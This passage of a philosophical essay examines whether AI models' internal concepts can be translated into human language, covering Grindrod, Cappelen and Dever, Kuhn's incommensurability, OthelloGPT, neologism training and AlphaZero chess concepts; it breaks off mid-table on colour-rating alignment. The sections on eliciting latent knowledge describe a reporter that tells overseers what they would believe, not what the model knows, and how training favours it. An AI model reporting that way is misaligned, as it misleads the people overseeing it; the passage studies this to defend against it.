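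Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, argues that this debate should focus on the words models use, which belong to a public language that existed before the models did. Philosophers have instead asked whether models satisfy theories of how *mental states* get their content. One theory he uses comes from Gareth Evans, who distinguished people who know the bearer of a name from people who only pick up the name from others. Someone who has only read about Aristotle can still use his name to refer to him. On this view, a model can use names in the same way, though it can't introduce a name for someone or keep the practice of using the name tied to that person.

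Grindrod's reply works better for "Aristotle" than for "bat", because "bat" has two meanings in a public language, and the language doesn't determine which one is meant. A model's internal representations may determine this. As Grindrod explains, a transformer adjusts its representation of each word to fit the surrounding text, so it represents "bank" differently in a passage about rivers and a passage about loans. If the model's representation of "bat" matches the one it uses for animals, and this leads it to mention wings in the next sentence, we have good reason to read the word as being about the animal. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues that models have robust internal representations, but leaves open whether they have the stable dispositions to act that intentions seem to need. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could therefore still deny that the model's representation is an intention,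 but it determines which meaning "bat" has, as Sita's intention does in their example.

Their argument, even if it is sound, applies only to a model's words. A smoke alarm has no intentions, but people can still ask whether it has detected smoke. Similarly, an activation can carry information about a theft even if the model's sentence "The diamond is gone" means nothing.

### Crediting a system with knowledge

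Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, look outside a system for the source of its content. In their example, a bank turns down Lucie's mortgage application because a neural network, SmartCredit, has given her a score of 550. She asks why 550 means that she is a poor credit risk. The bank shows her ten layers of 128 neurons each and the long list of numbers that her application produced, which doesn't help. With different training, the same starting network could have learned to assess people's political affiliation or predict their favourite films. When Lucie points to a neuron in the middle that holds the number 13,483 and asks what that means, the bank answers that it means nothing by itself.

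Cappelen and Dever answer her with an *externalist* theory, in which content depends partly on a system's history and surroundings. SmartCredit's scores are about credit because of how people built and trained it. Existing externalist theories were designed for human speakers, so Cappelen and Dever want to remove the features that only humans have. They use **knowledge maximisation** to choose among the different ways of doing this.

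The philosopher Timothy Williamson had proposed this principle as an improvement on charity. It favors the reading that credits a speaker with the most knowledge, which may not be the one with the most true beliefs. Suppose SmartCredit's scores happened to match the daily rainfall in some distant town. Reading them as rainfall reports would make them all true, but nobody could *know* the rainfall from an applicant's bank records, so the principle gives the match no weight. Cappelen and Dever call their version "interpreter-centric", which suggests that it concerns what a system's users can come to know from it. That would avoid having to decide whether SmartCredit itself knows anything.

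Knowledge maximisation is a better guide than agreement when a system has evidence that its interpreter lacks. But it can be hard to apply, because the interpreter needs some idea of what the system is in a position to know. SmartCredit learned by matching the scores that human assessors had given to millions of earlier applicants. Its score of 550 for Lucie could mean that she is a poor risk or that a human assessor would have given her 550, and both readings fit the training data equally well. If the assessors had been consistently wrong about some group of people, SmartCredit would have learned to repeat the mistake, and its scores would predict the assessors' judgments better than the applicants' actual risk.

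### The guarded vault

Christiano and colleagues built their problem of **eliciting latent knowledge** (ELK) around this kind of ambiguity. They imagine a vault that protects a diamond with cameras, robot arms and trap doors. An AI system plans how to use this equipment, and part of it, the *predictor*, forecasts what the cameras will show under a given plan. People approve plans whose forecasts look good. But a thief could take the diamond and put a screen showing a picture of it in front of the camera. The forecast would then look perfect, even though the predictor may have had to infer that there would be a screen in order to predict the picture.

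To find out what information the predictor contains, people add a *reporter*, which takes the predictor's activations and a question and answers in plain language. They train it on situations they understand and hope it will also answer correctly in situations they don't. But at least two very different reporters would do well in training: a **direct translator**, which answers according to what the predictor's activations represent, and a **human simulator**, which answers according to what a person watching the footage would believe.

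| Situation | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | An empty stand | No | No |
| A thief takes the diamond and puts up a screen | The diamond | No | Yes |

If people train the reporter only on cases like the top two rows, both reporters get every answer right and so receive the same training score. Mistakes in the training data make the problem worse. Suppose people label 1,000 cases and a screen fools them in ten. The direct translator agrees with 990 of their labels and the human simulator with all 1,000, so training that rewards agreement will favour the human simulator, which repeats their errors.

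Charity can mislead here because the reporter is in effect a translation manual from activations to English, and training chooses the manual on which the predictor agrees with us most often. Davidson's more careful interpreter would notice that the predictor had evidence about the screen that the people watching the footage lacked, and would expect it to disagree with them there. On Lewis's version of charity, we should also attribute to the predictor the beliefs it ought to have, given its evidence. But to do that, people would have to know what its evidence showed, and the reporter was supposed to provide that information.

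A reporter could also go wrong while using the predictor's activations in every answer. It might interpret them in whatever way makes the human labels come out true, much as the most powerful alignment maps matched a human algorithm to networks with random weights. The reporter would look like a translator, but the word "diamond" in its answers need not correspond to anything the predictor uses to track the diamond.

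### Attempts to favour the translator

Christiano and his colleagues developed their ideas through a game in which one side proposes a training method and the other describes a way it could fail. They reject a method if it fails in even one plausible case, because they want one that will still work for systems much more capable than their designers. Their counterexamples therefore show that a method isn't guaranteed to work, though it might still work in most cases.

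One way to get labels from someone who knows more is to have one person operate the vault and try to fool another who watches the footage. The operator knows when there is a screen, so his labels would penalise a reporter that copies the watcher. But a reporter could still get a perfect score by simulating the operator, and it would be wrong about any trick that neither person understood.

One strategy is to **use AI to improve people's understanding**. If other AI systems could explain the vault to people, those people could recognise more kinds of tampering and include them in the training data. But finding an explanation may take far more computing power than training the predictor did. For example, a predictor can become good at forecasting how a protein folds without anyone being able to explain why it folds that way. Anyone who insisted on an explanation first would fall behind those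 who didn't.

A training process could try to give people the predictor's picture of the world by searching for the changes to their beliefs that would most improve their predictions, rather than improving human science step by step. With these changes, people might know roughly what the predictor knows, using a similar amount of computing power. But the most accurate picture might leave out diamonds and thieves, and instead describe only atoms or use concepts that people couldn't follow. People would then have a very good theory of the vault but couldn't tell from it whether the diamond was safe.

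One proposal is to penalise complicated reporters. The human simulator has to contain a model of how a person thinks, which seems more complicated than reading an answer from the predictor. But if the predictor is more complicated than a human mind, translating its states could be harder than simulating a person, and the penalty would favour the simulator.

Penalising slow reporters could favour a translator over a simulator. The predictor has already computed where the diamond is, so a translator might only need to look up the result, while a simulator has to compute what a person would conclude. This advantage disappears if the predictor stores its result in a form that takes a lot of computation to decode.

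Each penalty relies on a claim about how hard translation is compared with simulation, and that claim could be true of some systems and false of others. The penalties might well help with current systems. Choosing better labels seems less promising as a complete solution, since a reporter can always simulate the best-informed person who labels the data. The search for a better picture of the world fails because people might be unable to use the picture they were given, which is more a problem of translation than of trust.

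### An impossibility result and newer proposals

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give the problem a mathematical form. They separate being *truthful*, which means giving the answer that is in fact correct, from being *honest*, which means reporting your own best guess. For a question about some hidden quantity $Y$, an honest answer is the value that is most probable according to the system's own model, given what it observes:

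$$\text{honest answer}=\arg\max_y P_{\text{system}}(Y=y\mid \text{what the system observes}).$$

The human simulator gives the value that is most probable given what the *evaluator* observes. Suppose the system has detected a screen and assigns a 2% chance to the diamond still being there, while someone who sees only the footage would assign 98%. If asked whether the diamond is still there, the simulator would answer yes, even though the honest answer is no. This can happen even when the evaluator reasons perfectly from what she can see, as she does in the paper's basic setup.

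According to the paper, a capable enough system with enough information will guess correctly in suitable environments, so its honest answers will also be true, and rewarding truth is then a reasonable way to encourage honesty. But if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that follow a learnable pattern, every system that performs as well as possible on that training will be a simulator. Even if she makes no mistakes in training, it may still produce a simulator if she would make mistakes in other situations. In one of the paper's examples, a human engineer correctly labels all the training data for a system that judges computer code. The system could learn either to recognise correct code or to predict the engineer's verdict, and its judgements would differ only on code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice.

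This result covers training methods that select systems only by how well they do on the training data. It shows that such methods can't guarantee honesty, but not how often they would fail. It doesn't rule out methods that also use another criterion, such as a system's simplicity or what researchers find inside it. In work on ELK, the penalties on complexity and computing time were attempts to supply such a criterion.

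*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) instead trains a language model under many levels of oversight and tells the model which level applies, so that it can learn how a good answer changes as the evaluator becomes better informed. Users then ask it for answers that an ideal evaluator would approve. The paper argues that models have relevant knowledge to draw on. For instance, they can often estimate whether their own answers are correct, and researchers have found truth-related directions in their activations without using labels.

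The idea is attractive because it rewards the model for distinguishing what is true from what a particular evaluator can see. But the training still stops at the best evaluator available. Beyond that point, the model could continue the pattern by giving answers based on its own information, or by giving the answers of a somewhat cleverer human who is still fooled by the screen. The impossibility result gives no reason to expect the first outcome unless something besides the training answers favours it.

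The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Christiano and his colleagues wrote their report, now works on formal explanations of how networks produce their behaviour. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one of its researchers hopes to monitor a model during training and detect new structure as it appears. A translator and a simulator that give identical answers in training should work differently inside, so this structure would provide evidence about which one the model had learned. A concept might also be easier to follow as it forms than to identify in a finished network. ELK remains unsolved, and none of these proposals yet offers a reliable way to produce the translator.

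### Why the two reporters are not rival translations in Quine's sense

Quine's rival translation manuals fit every fact, so neither is wrong, but the two reporters fit only the training data. When a thief has put up a screen, they give opposite answers about whether the diamond is there. This is underdetermination, which more evidence would settle, because someone can open the vault and look.

Friedl and colleagues recall that astronomers calculated Neptune's position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before anyone had knowingly seen the planet. In September 1846, Johann Galle pointed a telescope at that part of the sky and found Neptune about one degree from the calculated position. Anyone who had denied that the planet existed was wrong even before Galle looked. Similarly, people may lack the tools to check a reporter's answer today, even though the answer is either true or false.

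Opening the vault tests whether an answer is true, which isn't quite the same as whether it is a good translation. If the predictor has made a mistake, a faithful translator will pass it on, and a simulator might be right by luck. Over many cases, though, a translator's errors should follow the predictor's, while a simulator's should follow those of the people it imitates. Researchers can also intervene on the state that seems to represent the screen and see whether the reporter's answer changes.

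Part of Quine's problem would remain because of proxy functions. One reading could take the predictor's states to be about the diamond, and another could take them to be about everything in the universe except the diamond, with every predicate adjusted to match. Reporters built on these two readings would give the same yes-or-no answers in every case, so this indeterminacy is harmless to the diamond's owner. But she could lose the diamond if she relied on a simulator instead of a translator.

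ELK also assumes that there is something to translate. Christiano has said that a solution would be valuable even if it worked only in straightforward cases, where there is little doubt about what a model knows or how to describe it to a human. *Core assumptions of ELK* notes that the problem takes for granted that the predictor knows about the diamond, so its concepts must partly overlap with ours, however strange the rest may be. Without that overlap, there might be no natural difference between a translator and a simulator. Friedl and colleagues avoid the issue by assuming that the system and its developers divide the world into the same variables, and they ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that matches nothing in your own model. If the predictor had no concept of a diamond, we could still open the vault to learn whether the diamond was there, but we wouldn't learn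 what an honest reporter should have said.

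## Kuhn's local failures of translation, and learning a machine's concepts instead

If a model's concepts only partly overlap with ours, we need an account of the part that doesn't. Thomas Kuhn, an American historian and philosopher of science, worked for three decades on a similar problem about scientific theories. He came to think that a few words of an old theory can't be translated, but that we can still learn them.

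### From different worlds to a handful of words

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn called the theories on either side of a scientific revolution **incommensurable**. He meant that scientists on the two sides disagree about which problems a theory has to solve, connect the same words in different ways, and even "practice their trades in different worlds". Many readers took him to mean that the two sides couldn't communicate, or that the world itself depends on what scientists believe.

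*Kuhn's Changing Concept of Incommensurability* (Sankey 1993) traces how Kuhn narrowed this claim. In the 1970s he came to treat incommensurability as a problem of language alone and linked it to Quine's indeterminacy of translation. Sankey finds the link misleading because Quine thought no fact makes one of the rival translations correct, while Kuhn held that every translation is a compromise, which makes sense only if there is something for a translation to get wrong. Kuhn later drew the contrast himself in *Dubbing and Redubbing*, a paper for a 1986 colloquium, where he wrote that most of Quine's arguments could equally support the conclusion that, instead of infinitely many translations, "there are often none at all". He thought Quine had missed this possibility by assuming that every language can express whatever any other can.

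Kuhn set out his mature view in *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability*, a 1982 conference paper published in 1983. He now said that most of the words two theories share mean the same in both, and that translation fails only for a small group of words that scientists define in terms of each other, and for sentences containing them. He said this had been his original idea, though Sankey doubts that Kuhn stated it clearly in the 1962 book.

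The word "incommensurable" comes from geometry. If the sides of a square are 1 unit long, no fraction gives the exact length of its diagonal, which is √2. But 99/70 is within 0.01% of it, and we can always find a closer fraction. Kuhn argued that we can compare two things without an exact common measure. For example, two theories can predict different positions for the same planet, even if neither has words for everything in the other.

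Translation between two theories fails only if a word used in one cannot be defined in the other. A change of meaning alone is not enough. Sankey points out that if two words swapped meanings, we could still translate both, and that a phrase can often replace a missing word.

### Taxonomies that cut across each other

Kuhn thought definitions fail when two theories sort the same things into groups that cut across each other. One of his examples is how astronomers grouped heavenly bodies before and after Copernicus, who argued that the Earth circles the Sun.

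| | Sun | Moon | Mars | Earth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A planet before Copernicus? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A planet after Copernicus? | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The old group and the new one both include Mars, but each also includes something the other leaves out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* likewise attributes local failures of translation to this kind of cross-classification.

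Kuhn thought we could learn both the old and new meanings of "planet", but that one language couldn't use both as names of kinds, even if we called them "old-planet" and "new-planet". We use the name of a kind to form expectations about its members. Someone who relied on both words would expect Mars to circle the Earth, as the Moon does, and also to circle the Sun, as the Earth does. In later papers Kuhn therefore held that the kinds a language names may overlap only if one includes the other, as mammals include dogs.

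On this view, a historian who adds old words to her vocabulary has to reserve them for talking about the past. Kuhn compared such words to "grue", which philosophers invented for things that are green if someone examines them before a certain date and blue otherwise. The definition is easy to follow, but nobody uses "grue" to predict the colour of the next emerald.

A description can pick out exactly the right things and still leave out why people grouped them together. Chemists in 1750 thought of water as liquid by nature, and some of their recent predecessors had used the word for liquids in general. So "H₂O" is a poor translation of their word, because ice and steam are also H₂O. A modern chemist can do better with "closely packed H₂O molecules in rapid relative motion", which picks out nearly the same samples. But chemists in 1750 treated solids and liquids as different substances, while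 modern chemists recognize that one substance can be either. A modern reader couldn't learn from the longer description that someone in 1750 would have regarded ice and water as different kinds of thing.

### Phlogiston, one use at a time

Kuhn's main example in the 1983 paper is phlogiston, from the chemistry that Lavoisier's theory of oxygen replaced. In that chemistry, metals and things that burn contain phlogiston, which escapes when they burn or rust. Charcoal was supposed to be rich in phlogiston, which explained why heating an ore with charcoal produces metal. Phlogiston was also a *principle*, an ingredient that gives things their characteristic properties. This explained why metals look much more alike than their ores do.

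The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued that a modern reader can translate the word by looking at what a chemist was referring to each time they used it.

| An eighteenth-century chemist's remark | What a modern reader can say |
|---|---|
| "Dephlogisticated air" is pleasant to breathe. | The chemist has breathed oxygen, and the remark is true of oxygen. |
| The "inflammable air" that acid releases from a metal is phlogiston. | The gas is hydrogen. |
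| A burning candle gives off phlogiston. | No such substance exists. The wax combines with oxygen. |

Kitcher's method explains how these chemists could discover so much while using a word that, as they defined it, refers to nothing. It also lets us say which of their remarks were true.

Kuhn accepted that modern chemists can specify what "phlogiston" refers to in various uses, but he denied that this amounts to a translation. Eighteenth-century chemists explained the word using others, such as "principle" and "element", that have no modern equivalent either. A student had to learn all these words together before she could use any of them. Kuhn objected that Kitcher, like Quine, required a translation to preserve only what words refer to.

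The dispute depends partly on what we want a translation to do. Kitcher's method is enough if we want to know which gas was in the jar, but it is less useful for predicting what the chemist will say next. A reader who replaces the word with "oxygen" in one sentence and "hydrogen" in another cannot see why the chemist expects charcoal to turn an ore into metal, or why he connects this with the way metals shine. Someone who has learned the whole theory can see both. This difference matters for AI because we want to know both whether a model's answer is true and what the model is likely to do with it.

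### Becoming bilingual

A historian who explains phlogiston in modern English may seem to be translating it, and Davidson raised much the same objection to Kuhn. Kuhn replied that she is teaching her readers part of another language. He thought that Quine's radical translator was really a language learner too. A learner who succeeds becomes bilingual, but that doesn't mean she can translate every sentence of the new language into her own.

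Definitions play very little part in this kind of learning. Kuhn describes how physics students learn Newton's words "force", "mass" and "weight". They start with some mathematics and ordinary words for objects, places and times, and teachers then show them examples. Children tend to think a thrown ball needs a force to keep it moving but a falling stone doesn't. For Newton, both motions involve forces, and only motion in a straight line at constant speed needs none. Kuhn still remembered the demonstration that helped him change his mind, in which a block of ice slid across a sheet of glass.

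Two students can learn these words in different ways. One first meets mass in Newton's second law, which says that force equals mass times acceleration:

$$F=ma .$$

One student measures a body's mass by how much a known force accelerates it, and later discovers the law of gravity as a fact about masses. Another student first meets mass in the law of gravity, as the quantity that makes bodies attract each other, and later discovers that $F=ma$. The two students will agree about every ordinary case. But suppose the Moon moves in a way that Newton's theory doesn't predict. The first student can consider changing the law of gravity but not $F=ma$, because $F=ma$ is part of what she means by "mass". The second student can consider changing $F=ma$ but not the law of gravity. Nobody could have known that they differed before the surprising observation.

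Someone who learns a network's concept from examples faces the same risk. She might classify every case she has studied as the network does, and still classify the next one differently.

Kuhn assumed that with enough imagination and effort, a speaker of one language can learn to understand anything said in another. He didn't argue for this in *Dubbing and Redubbing*, and his evidence came from historians who had learned to read Aristotle or Newton. Those authors had human brains and senses, lived among familiar objects, and wrote for human readers. His examples are a reason to expect that people can learn each other's concepts, but they don't show whether people can learn a machine's.

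### Black and white, mine and theirs

The Othello network that Chalmers discusses provides a small example of taxonomies that cut across each other. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained it in 2022 on lists of legal moves, without showing it a board. When classifying squares as black, white or empty, a linear probe, which can only add up activations with different weights, got roughly one in five wrong, while a small non-linear probe got fewer than one in fifty wrong. It therefore looked as if the network kept track of the board in a complicated form.

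In 2023 Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found a simpler explanation. The network sorts discs by whether they belong to the player about to move.

| Colour of the disc | Player about to move | How the network sorts it |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | Mine |
| Black | White | Theirs |
| White | Black | Theirs |
| White | White | Mine |

Each of our two groups contains some of the network's "mine" and some of its "theirs". To see why this defeats a linear probe, let $s$ be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let $t$ be +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. The network's distinction is then

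$$m=s\times t ,$$

which is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "theirs". To recover the colour, a probe has to multiply $m$ by $t$, and no weighted sum of the two will do this in all four cases. A non-linear probe can do the multiplication itself, so its success said little about how the network sorted the discs. When Nanda and his co-authors trained linear probes to look for "mine" and "theirs" instead, these got over 99% of squares right in the later layers. They could also change the network's choice of moves by pushing its activations from one to the other.

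The network's way of sorting makes sense because it has to predict moves for both players. A legal move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. When discs are sorted into "mine" and "theirs", the same rule works on every turn.

This case supports Kitcher more than Kuhn. We can translate "mine" as "black" on Black's turns and as "white" on White's turns. English also has a phrase that covers both, "belonging to the player about to move". The researchers had tested for the wrong human words. The categories cut across each other, but anyone who knows the game already understands turns, so there is no group of unfamiliar words to learn together. But someone who had seen only photographs of Othello boards couldn't define "mine" from black and white alone, and would first have to learn that players take turns.

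*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 analysis, reported that the network works out the state of the board from many separate local rules. "Mine" and "theirs" still describe the result well, but they don't describe how the network computes it.

### A more radical incommensurability

Kuhn's account depends on a large shared vocabulary around the words that don't translate. Fazi (2020), in *Beyond Human*, wants a more radical version of incommensurability that applies to human and machine abstraction in general. She starts from AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, without records of human games, but her main example is the recognition of handwritten digits. A person may recognise a zero because it looks like an upright oval. A deep network trains on thousands of scans and detects complicated patterns of lighter and darker pixels. Fazi says that no human would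 or could have formed these representations.

She argues that a communicator and a receiver need some common experience to share an abstraction, and that humans and machines have none. Researchers who examine a network's internals to explain it may therefore find nothing to translate, "because the possibility of human representation never existed in the first place".

The example doesn't support such a strong conclusion. The network and the person use different methods, but they put nearly the same marks in the same group. Fazi also describes the network's method in ordinary English. Perhaps no one can follow all the calculations, but long calculations can be hard to follow even when every step uses familiar concepts. Her requirement of common experience also seems too strict. People blind from birth can learn a good deal about colours from sighted people, including how colours mix and which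 ones look similar.

Fazi herself mentions Kuhn's view that we may be able to make a word intelligible even if we can't translate it. On that view, people might still be able to learn a machine's abstractions. She often says that humans can't represent these abstractions "at present", which is a weaker claim than saying they never could.

### Stand-ins for concepts

A network might not have concepts in the ordinary sense. Boge (2024) argues in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* that networks instead develop **functional concept proxies**, which play the causal role of a concept in some tasks but not in others.

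One of Boge's examples is an image-generating network in which David Bau and colleagues found units that were active where it drew trees. As they switched off more of these units, the network drew fewer trees. In this task, the units did what a concept of a tree would do. But the network also sometimes drew greyish-violet smudges in its bedrooms, and the researchers traced these to particular units too. Boge thinks a person learning what bedrooms are like would never associate beds with smudges. He concludes that the network has learned which pixels tend to occur together, but lacks the web of meaningful connections that concepts require.

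Boge considers the alternative that networks have concepts alien to us. In a well-known experiment, researchers changed a photograph of a panda too slightly for people to notice, and a network then confidently labelled it a gibbon. Boge finds it contrived to say that the network's concept of a gibbon is so strange that it includes this picture. If a police officer failed to recognise a fugitive wearing a little make-up, we wouldn't say that the officer had an alien concept of the man. This is a useful warning against treating every odd mistake as a sign of an odd concept.

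Networks can also do well for reasons that people don't grasp. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to small cues from his trainer. In Boge's *Actually Smart Hans Problem*, by contrast, a network relies on a pattern that holds throughout the data but that no human has a concept for. Scientists would then have accurate predictions without understanding why they were accurate.

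A network called SciNet shows how this could happen. Its designers trained it to predict the position of a swinging pendulum, and made it compress its observations into three numbers. One number matched the strength of the force pulling the pendulum back, another matched how quickly the swing dies away, and the network barely used the third. The designers could recognise the first two because physicists already had quantities to compare them with. If they had trained SciNet on something physicists didn't understand, they would not have known what to compare the numbers with.

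Boge says that nothing about networks makes this problem inevitable, and that researchers might develop the concepts they lack. He also expects the problem to be worse while networks have only proxies, because a system with real concepts could probably help to teach us. Even if we call the network's distinction a proxy, the question of translation still arises, because we can ask whether people could learn to draw that distinction.

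### Teaching a model a new word

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose that people and machines make new words, or **neologisms**, for concepts that only one side has. They expect that even a familiar label, such as "sentiment", means something slightly different for a network. A new word would remind researchers of this difference and be short enough to combine with other words, as "house" combines with "boat" and "court".

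Language models turn each word into a list of numbers before processing it. To add a word, Hewitt and colleagues create a new list, $E_w$, and leave every other number in the model as it was. They then collect instructions $x$ that contain the new word, and pair each with a response they want, $y_c$, and one they don't, $y_r$. Training adjusts only $E_w$, to make the first kind of response more likely than the second:

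$$\min_{E_w}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(x,y_c,y_r)\big].$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is a penalty that falls as the model becomes more likely to give the response they want. Since nothing else has changed, the model behaves exactly as before unless someone uses the word.

They tried this with an early Gemma model of 2 billion parameters, which was bad at controlling the length of its answers. When they asked for responses of 600 to 1,000 words, it wrote too little for every instruction they tested. Its recipe for tiramisu was 344 words too short. They then replaced "ensure" in "ensure that the response is between 600 and 1,000 words" with a new word they had trained on 700 instructions. Many more responses then had the right length.

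Another new word stood for variety. Hewitt and colleagues tested it by asking the model to guess a randomly picked number from 1 to 9. Random guesses would have a 69% chance of finding the number within 10 tries and over 99% within 40. But the model nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so its chance was only about 20% even after 100 tries. With the new word in the prompt, its guesses varied much more and its chance of finding the number rose sharply.

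Both words teach the model something that people already understand. Only one experiment went in the other direction, training a new word that would capture the model's own standard for a good response. The researchers had the model write seven responses to each instruction and score them from 1 to 5, then trained the word on the difference between its highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses. The model wrote an effusive tiramisu recipe when they asked for one that was "extremely" good in this sense, but refused when they asked for one that was "extremely not" good, apparently because it tended to score refusals lowest. The effect on the scores was modest, with averages of 3.8 and 3.2.

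Strikingly, the model could use the word with "not", a combination it had never seen in training. But we can say in ordinary English what people learned from the experiment, which is that the model favors rich language and disfavors refusals. Hewitt and colleagues accept that a new word may also refer to a concept we don't understand, in which case the word is only a convenient label.

They also concede that any concept might be describable in existing words if the description is long enough. Their title is therefore stronger than their argument, which mainly shows that existing words can be clumsy and misleading. Kuhn would have had a different worry, because he thought that adding selected words to a modern vocabulary isn't enough to express an old theory when the theory's words depend on each other.

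Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim continued this work with Oyvind Tafjord later in 2025, in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. They trained new words for flattery, incorrect answers and other kinds of response, and showed that a model can learn several of them together. This partly answers Kuhn's worry, although people can already explain these concepts separately. They also prompted the model to describe what its new words meant, and tested a description by putting it into a prompt in place of the new word and checking whether it had the same effect. Some descriptions passed this test and made sense to people. But they also found what they call machine-only synonyms, existing words that affect the model much as the new word does but seem unrelated to it to people. So an English expression can work as a translation for the model without helping anyone understand the new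 word.

### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

The best evidence that people can learn a machine's concepts comes from chess. In 2023, Lisa Schut and colleagues, including Kim, published a study of AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that taught itself chess and plays far better than any human. They looked for ideas in its play that strong players might not know and tried to teach those ideas to grandmasters.

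Before choosing a move, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations. The researchers compared the activations along the line it preferred, $z^{+}$, with those along a worse line it had considered, $z^{-}$. They searched for a direction $v$ in which the preferred line scored higher:

$$v\cdot z^{+}>v\cdot z^{-}.$$

They favoured directions that used few of the network's numbers, and treated each direction they found as a candidate concept. The positions that best illustrated a concept were those where it clearly separated the better line from the worse one.

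A candidate concept then had to pass two tests. To check whether another network could learn it, the researchers trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the concept, then tested whether it chose better moves in new positions of the same kind. To test for novelty, they recorded AlphaZero's activations on positions from its own games and from games between strong human players, and found the main directions in which each set varied. They counted the candidate as new if they could rebuild it more accurately from the directions in AlphaZero's games than from those in the human games.

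This test is sensible but indirect. It shows that an idea plays a larger part in AlphaZero's games than in human ones. A human player might still know the idea and rarely have reason to use it.

Four grandmasters took part, and according to Hewitt and colleagues, each had won a world championship title. They first chose moves in a set of positions, then studied the moves AlphaZero preferred, and finally chose moves in new positions that illustrated the same concepts. Nobody gave them a definition or a verbal explanation. Kuhn's physics students learned in much the same way, by working through examples until they could handle new cases.

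All four players agreed with AlphaZero more often at the end than at the beginning, though some improved much more than others. Such a small study can't establish much. Each player saw only a few dozen positions, so one or two moves could change a score noticeably. If each player had been equally likely to improve or get worse, all four would have improved by chance one time in sixteen. There was also no comparison group that spent the same time on ordinary chess puzzles, so some of the improvement may have come from practice, or from a general sense that AlphaZero tends to play surprising moves.

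Even a large improvement wouldn't show that a player had learned exactly AlphaZero's concept. As with the students who learn "mass" from different laws, the player's concept might match the program's on the positions in the study but differ elsewhere. Further tests on unusual positions could reveal this, and would be worth doing because a player who had learned only a similar concept would sometimes mispredict the program while feeling sure that she understood it.

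If the grandmasters did learn these concepts, that counts against the view that people can never understand what a machine discovers for itself. This is true even if the players couldn't put the concepts into words, since Kuhn's bilingual can also understand a word that she can't translate.

But the study doesn't show whether people could learn every concept in AlphaZero. The researchers picked concepts that another network could learn from a limited number of examples, and taught them to some of the best chess players in the world. They would have discarded any concept too complicated to teach this way before a grandmaster saw it. A grandmaster's failure to learn a concept would also have been hard to interpret, because better examples or another year of study might have helped.

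## Matching two systems of concepts by their structure alone

The grandmasters could learn from AlphaZero because they and the program analyzed the same chess positions. A translator may have no shared examples. She might know how similar the concepts within each system are to one another, but have nothing that links a concept in one system to a concept in the other. She can still try to build a dictionary by looking for the matching that best preserves those similarities.

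### Three concepts and a swap

Suppose people rate how different three animals are from one another, and we measure the distances between three of a network's internal states on the same scale.

| Human concepts | Distance | Network states | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog and wolf | 2 | Q and R | 2 |
| Dog and cat | 3 | P and Q | 3 |
| Wolf and cat | 4 | P and R | 4 |

Dog and wolf are the only pair of concepts at distance 2, and Q and R are the only pair of states at distance 2, so dog and wolf must match Q and R in some order. Dog is at distance 3 from cat, and Q is at distance 3 from P, so dog matches Q, wolf matches R and cat matches P. Each of the other five ways to match the three concepts with the three states gets at least two distances wrong.

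Now suppose the distances are 2, 3 and 3 in both systems, so that cat is equally far from dog and wolf. Cat still matches P, but dog could match Q and wolf R, or the other way round, and both dictionaries preserve every distance. More precise measurements of the same distances wouldn't help. Mathematicians call a rearrangement that leaves a structure unchanged a **symmetry**. Real measurements are noisy, so distances of 3 and 3.1 may cause the same problem.

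This resembles Quine's problem, because two dictionaries fit all the structural evidence but give Q different meanings. But a proxy function reinterprets the relations along with the objects, so it works on any structure. Here we keep the meaning of "distance" fixed, so a swap is possible only if the structure has a symmetry, and a structure with distances of 2, 3 and 4 has none.

A swap is also easier to rule out. We could add "sheepdog", which is much closer to dog than to wolf, or show the network one picture of a wolf and see which state becomes active. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (Hu, 2025) similarly argues that a few examples can be enough to convey a concept between agents with similar experience. So the swap is only a case of underdetermination. Even a perfect match would not affect Quine's claim about reference, since it would show only that Q has the same place among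 the network's states as "dog" has among our concepts.

### Ninety-three colours

Philosophers have long asked whether one person's red could be another person's green without anyone noticing. If the similarities between colours had a perfect symmetry, comparing similarities could never reveal such a swap.

Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2023), in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences*, used ratings from 426 people with typical colour vision. The participants had looked at pairs drawn from 93 colours and rated how different they were, from 0 to 7. The researchers then asked two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to rate the same pairs, giving each colour only as the code that web pages use for it. An algorithm received the two tables of ratings without the names of the colours, and searched for the matching with the lowest cost:

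$$\min_{\Gamma}\sum_{i,j,k,l}\big(D_{ij}-D'_{kl}\big)^2\,\Gamma_{ik}\,\Gamma_{jl}.$$

Here $D_{ij}$ is how different colours $i$ and $j$ seem to people, $D'_{kl}$ is how different the model rates colours $k$ and $l$, and $\Gamma_{ik}$ is how strongly the matching pairs $i$ with $k$. In the animal example, if we count each pair once, wrongly swapping dog and wolf gives a total squared difference of $(3-4)^2+(4-3)^2=2$ when the distances are 2, 3 and 4, and 0 when they are 2, 3 and 3.

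The researchers used the colours' names only to check the result. They also tried two standard formulas for colour difference, LAB and RGB, in place of a language model.

| Compared with typical human ratings | Correlation | Colours matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| LAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| Guessing | – | 1.1% |

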